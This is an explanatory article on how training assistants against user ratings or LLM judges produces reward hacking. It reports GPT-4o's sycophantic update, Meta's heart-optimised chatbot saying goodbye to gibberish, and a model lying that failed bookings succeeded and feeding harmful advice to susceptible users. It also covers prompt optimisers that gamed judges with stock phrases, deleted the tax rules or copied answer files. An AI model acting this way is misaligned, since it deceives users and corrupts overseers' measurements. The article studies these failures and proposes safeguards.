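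Choosing releases by a score involves much less optimisation, but the best score can be partly luck. If the shop writes 20 versions of the assistant's instructions that all succeed 80% of the time, and tests each on a different 100 conversations, the best will score about 87% by chance. Retesting on new conversations removes the luck, but not any advantage that comes from the judge's errors.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

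On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

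Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It decided to release the new version based on the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions.

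The user trial was a weak check on this update. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up. If users liked being flattered, both the training and the trial would favour flattery.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the system instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first public explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

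OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, and to act on testers' impressions of them even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before release.

The company didn't publish an experiment that separates the thumbs reward from the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the reward caused. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models at different stages of training and found some evidence that later training matters. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models were trained as assistants, and present in every one afterwards. Some of those models were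 trained only to imitate example answers, so ratings can't be the only cause.

### Training on users' reactions

Meta has published the kind of figures that are missing from OpenAI's accounts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. They then tested the model on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained directly for hearts. The average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live use. The model is therefore an excellent predictor of hearts when it is used to monitor the chatbot or compare ordinary releases.

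The team then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in live use | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A predictor can use that association harmlessly, but a chatbot trained on the predictions can raise its score by saying goodbye. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight answered gibberish with a farewell turn after turn. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The team had guarded against the familiar problem of replies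 getting longer to earn a higher score, and length hardly changed.

The 28% gain is a rise from 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per 1,000 messages, which is little evidence about the messages that received none. The loss of helpfulness is also uncertain, because the helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, and users may value a warm reply more than annotators do. Still, part of the loss is probably real, because the predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised proper refusals.

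Hearts are an even worse target when users can't see whether the assistant did its job. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it admitted the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. If the kettle shop rewarded every "ok thanks", it would be training its assistant to tell customers that failed refunds had gone through.

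In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them such replies, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. The researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, and a language model played the users, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but give little evidence of how often it happens.

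In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied the effects of continuing this kind of training for weeks. Two small models each handled 30 simulated airline and retail customers a day. Every night they trained on the conversations that a separate judge had accepted after reading only the customer's request and reaction. The judge generally interpreted the customers' reactions correctly. But the customers couldn't see the booking database, and in 80% of the accepted conversations the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it.

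After 30 days of nightly training on thanks, the larger model's success rate on test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. The success rate of a version trained only on verified successes also fell, to 13%, so the nightly training did some harm even when the lessons were correct. With three runs of each version, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the version trained on verified successes ended at 35% and the one trained on thanks at 2%.

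### The case for using feedback anyway

An operator that never acts on user feedback has to rely on its experts to think of everything. Suppose the kettle shop's assistant asks for a photograph of the damage before telling customers whether they qualify for a refund. Customers find this infuriating, but the shop's rubric doesn't mention it. If the shop uses only the rubric to improve its assistant, it will never fix the problem. Han and colleagues make the same argument about expert annotators, who follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary users' goals. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said thumbs ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

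*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether complaints that users type can improve a model. The researchers searched 148,715 public ChatGPT conversations using criteria adapted from SPUR, and found praise or complaints in about 13%. When a user complained, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted and wrote a better reply. The researchers then trained three open models to prefer the better reply to the one the user had complained about. In a second version, each open model wrote both replies itself, using the summary to guide the better one.

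The table shows how often each trained model won and lost against its original, with a GPT-4 model judging by general criteria.

| Model | Trained on GPT-4o's replies | Trained on its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 54% won, 32% lost | 43% won, 40% lost |
| Llama 3 | 48% won, 35% lost | 41% won, 40% lost |
| Mistral | 50% won, 36% lost | 37% won, 47% lost |

Most of the gain in the first column probably came from imitating a stronger model, and the judge may have favoured replies in the style of its own family. But when the judge also saw a summary of what the user had asked for, all six trained models won 52% to 67% of comparisons and lost only 24% to 37%. The test conversations came from users who weren't in the training data. The models had therefore learned something about what users want that a judge with general criteria largely missed. In the training data, too, the judge tended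 to prefer the reply the user had disliked until it saw the summary. But GPT-4o wrote those summaries, and nobody asked the users whether they preferred the new replies.

Behaviour may add information that the text lacks. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) predicted which of two conversations the same person had rated higher. A language model that read the transcripts was right 70% of the time, a program that used only timing and how far the conversation moved between subjects was right 68% of the time, and the two together reached 80%. They propose this as a training reward but haven't trained a model on it. Meta's predictor also looked excellent before it was used in training, so these results don't show that the reward would remain accurate once a model is trained on it.

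Paid annotators may also prefer agreeable answers. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't tailor its flattery to them. Shapira and colleagues suspect ratings are most biased when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person is likely to share any mistake in the question. They haven't tested this, but almost all user feedback comes from the person who asked.

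A reasonable compromise is to use feedback to find problems and a different measure to decide whether the assistant has solved them. If customers complain about photographs, the shop can change that step and measure the result, without rewarding every reply that avoids a complaint. To limit the damage when an operator does train on reactions, Meta's researchers suggest optimising for hearts only while the helpfulness score stays high, so that extra hearts can't make up for a less helpful reply.

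### Optimising against a judge

Many teams improve an assistant by rewriting its instructions, and some have a language model do the rewriting. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of doing this for contract review and code assessment. One model proposes a change to the instructions, the system reruns the test cases, and the change stays if the score doesn't fall.

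In one optimisation loop, a judge compared the assistant's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser found phrases that made the judge more likely to pass an explanation, and had the assistant open every explanation with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant got no better at finding faulty clauses.

Other gains came from errors in the software and data around the judge. In a loop meant to improve a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the average human score than the 4s and 5s the judge had given before, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. In another case, a data error had marked a contract as compliant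 although it lacked the required tax clauses. The assistant correctly objected, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the assistant's instructions. If the score had been used only for measurement, the data error would have produced one wrong grade.

Some assistants could also open files left over from earlier tests and copied the expected answers from them. They passed all 47 cases in one set, compared with 68.1% once the files were gone. A badly written case exposed the copying, because it required the assistant to report a full stop as a serious violation, which no assistant would do if it read the contract honestly. Wahi now includes an impossible case in each set, so that a perfect score prompts an investigation.

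Four rounds of adding stricter definitions and rules to the judge's rubric did not make the judge match the reference scores for 54 code directories more often. Making it write its reasons before its score raised exact matches from 46% at the start to 52%, a difference of only three directories.

These reports come from one engineer's systems, all running on one family of models. A model produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each result comes from a single run. Other teams therefore can't use the study to estimate how often to expect such failures. The individual cases are still informative because each mechanism, such as the silent 3 out of 5, could occur in any similar system.

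### How well the safeguards work

Wahi sets aside test cases that the optimiser never sees. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence of real improvement, but the 10.5-point gain represents only two cases, and repeating a test could change the result by one case.

Holding back conversations also can't reveal a flaw in the judge. If a stock phrase raises the judge's scores, it will do so on new conversations too, and scores on the training and held-back conversations will rise together. The shop needs a measure that works differently from the training score, such as payment records for an assistant trained on a judge's verdicts. It must also use that measure sparingly, because a team that tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the best payment record is optimising that measure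 too.

**Delayed outcomes.** The assistant can't change a payment record by persuading the customer, and checking the record after ten working days reveals bounced refunds that an immediate rating misses. However, waiting for outcomes slows improvement. An assistant can also raise a delayed success rate by avoiding difficult cases. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The refund success rate leaves out customers who give up before requesting a refund, so the shop should also track how many complaints about broken goods end without a request.

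People can notice a change that no existing measure covers. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong, and Meta's researchers found the repeated farewells by reading replies. Reviewers should therefore compare randomly chosen conversations from before and after training, without a fixed list of faults to look for, and somebody must have the authority to stop a release because of what the reviewers find.

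Review is least likely to catch faults that affect few users, because a random sample of conversations may contain too few cases to show a pattern. Sampling extra conversations with vulnerable or unusually trusting users would help, if the operator can identify those users.

**Separate judges for training and testing.** A model's grades of its own work are a poor guide for training it. In a simulated shop, Kongsilp trained small models each night on the purchases they had graded as successful. Their average test score rose from about 13 out of 100 to 55 in a week, then fell to 27 by day 14, while models trained on the true outcomes stayed above 60. With a separate judge that never changed, four of five models stayed between 53 and 60 for two weeks. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 for unknown reasons, even though at least 90% of their training examples were correct.

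*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) supports using a different judge for the final test from the one used in training. Models trained against a small Qwen judge learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns and offer several alternative replies in brackets. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. Claude was also a far stronger judge, which may explain the result as much as its independence does.

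A second judge offers less protection when both judges make the same mistakes, as even judges from different companies often do. It also stops being independent if the team uses its verdicts to filter training data or to choose between versions every week. The kettle shop could use one judge for daily changes, run the other only before a release, and have people check a sample of the conversations on which the two disagree. If the first judge's score keeps rising while the second judge's score and the payment records show no improvement, the shop should go back to the earlier version and find out which replies the first judge is scoring higher.
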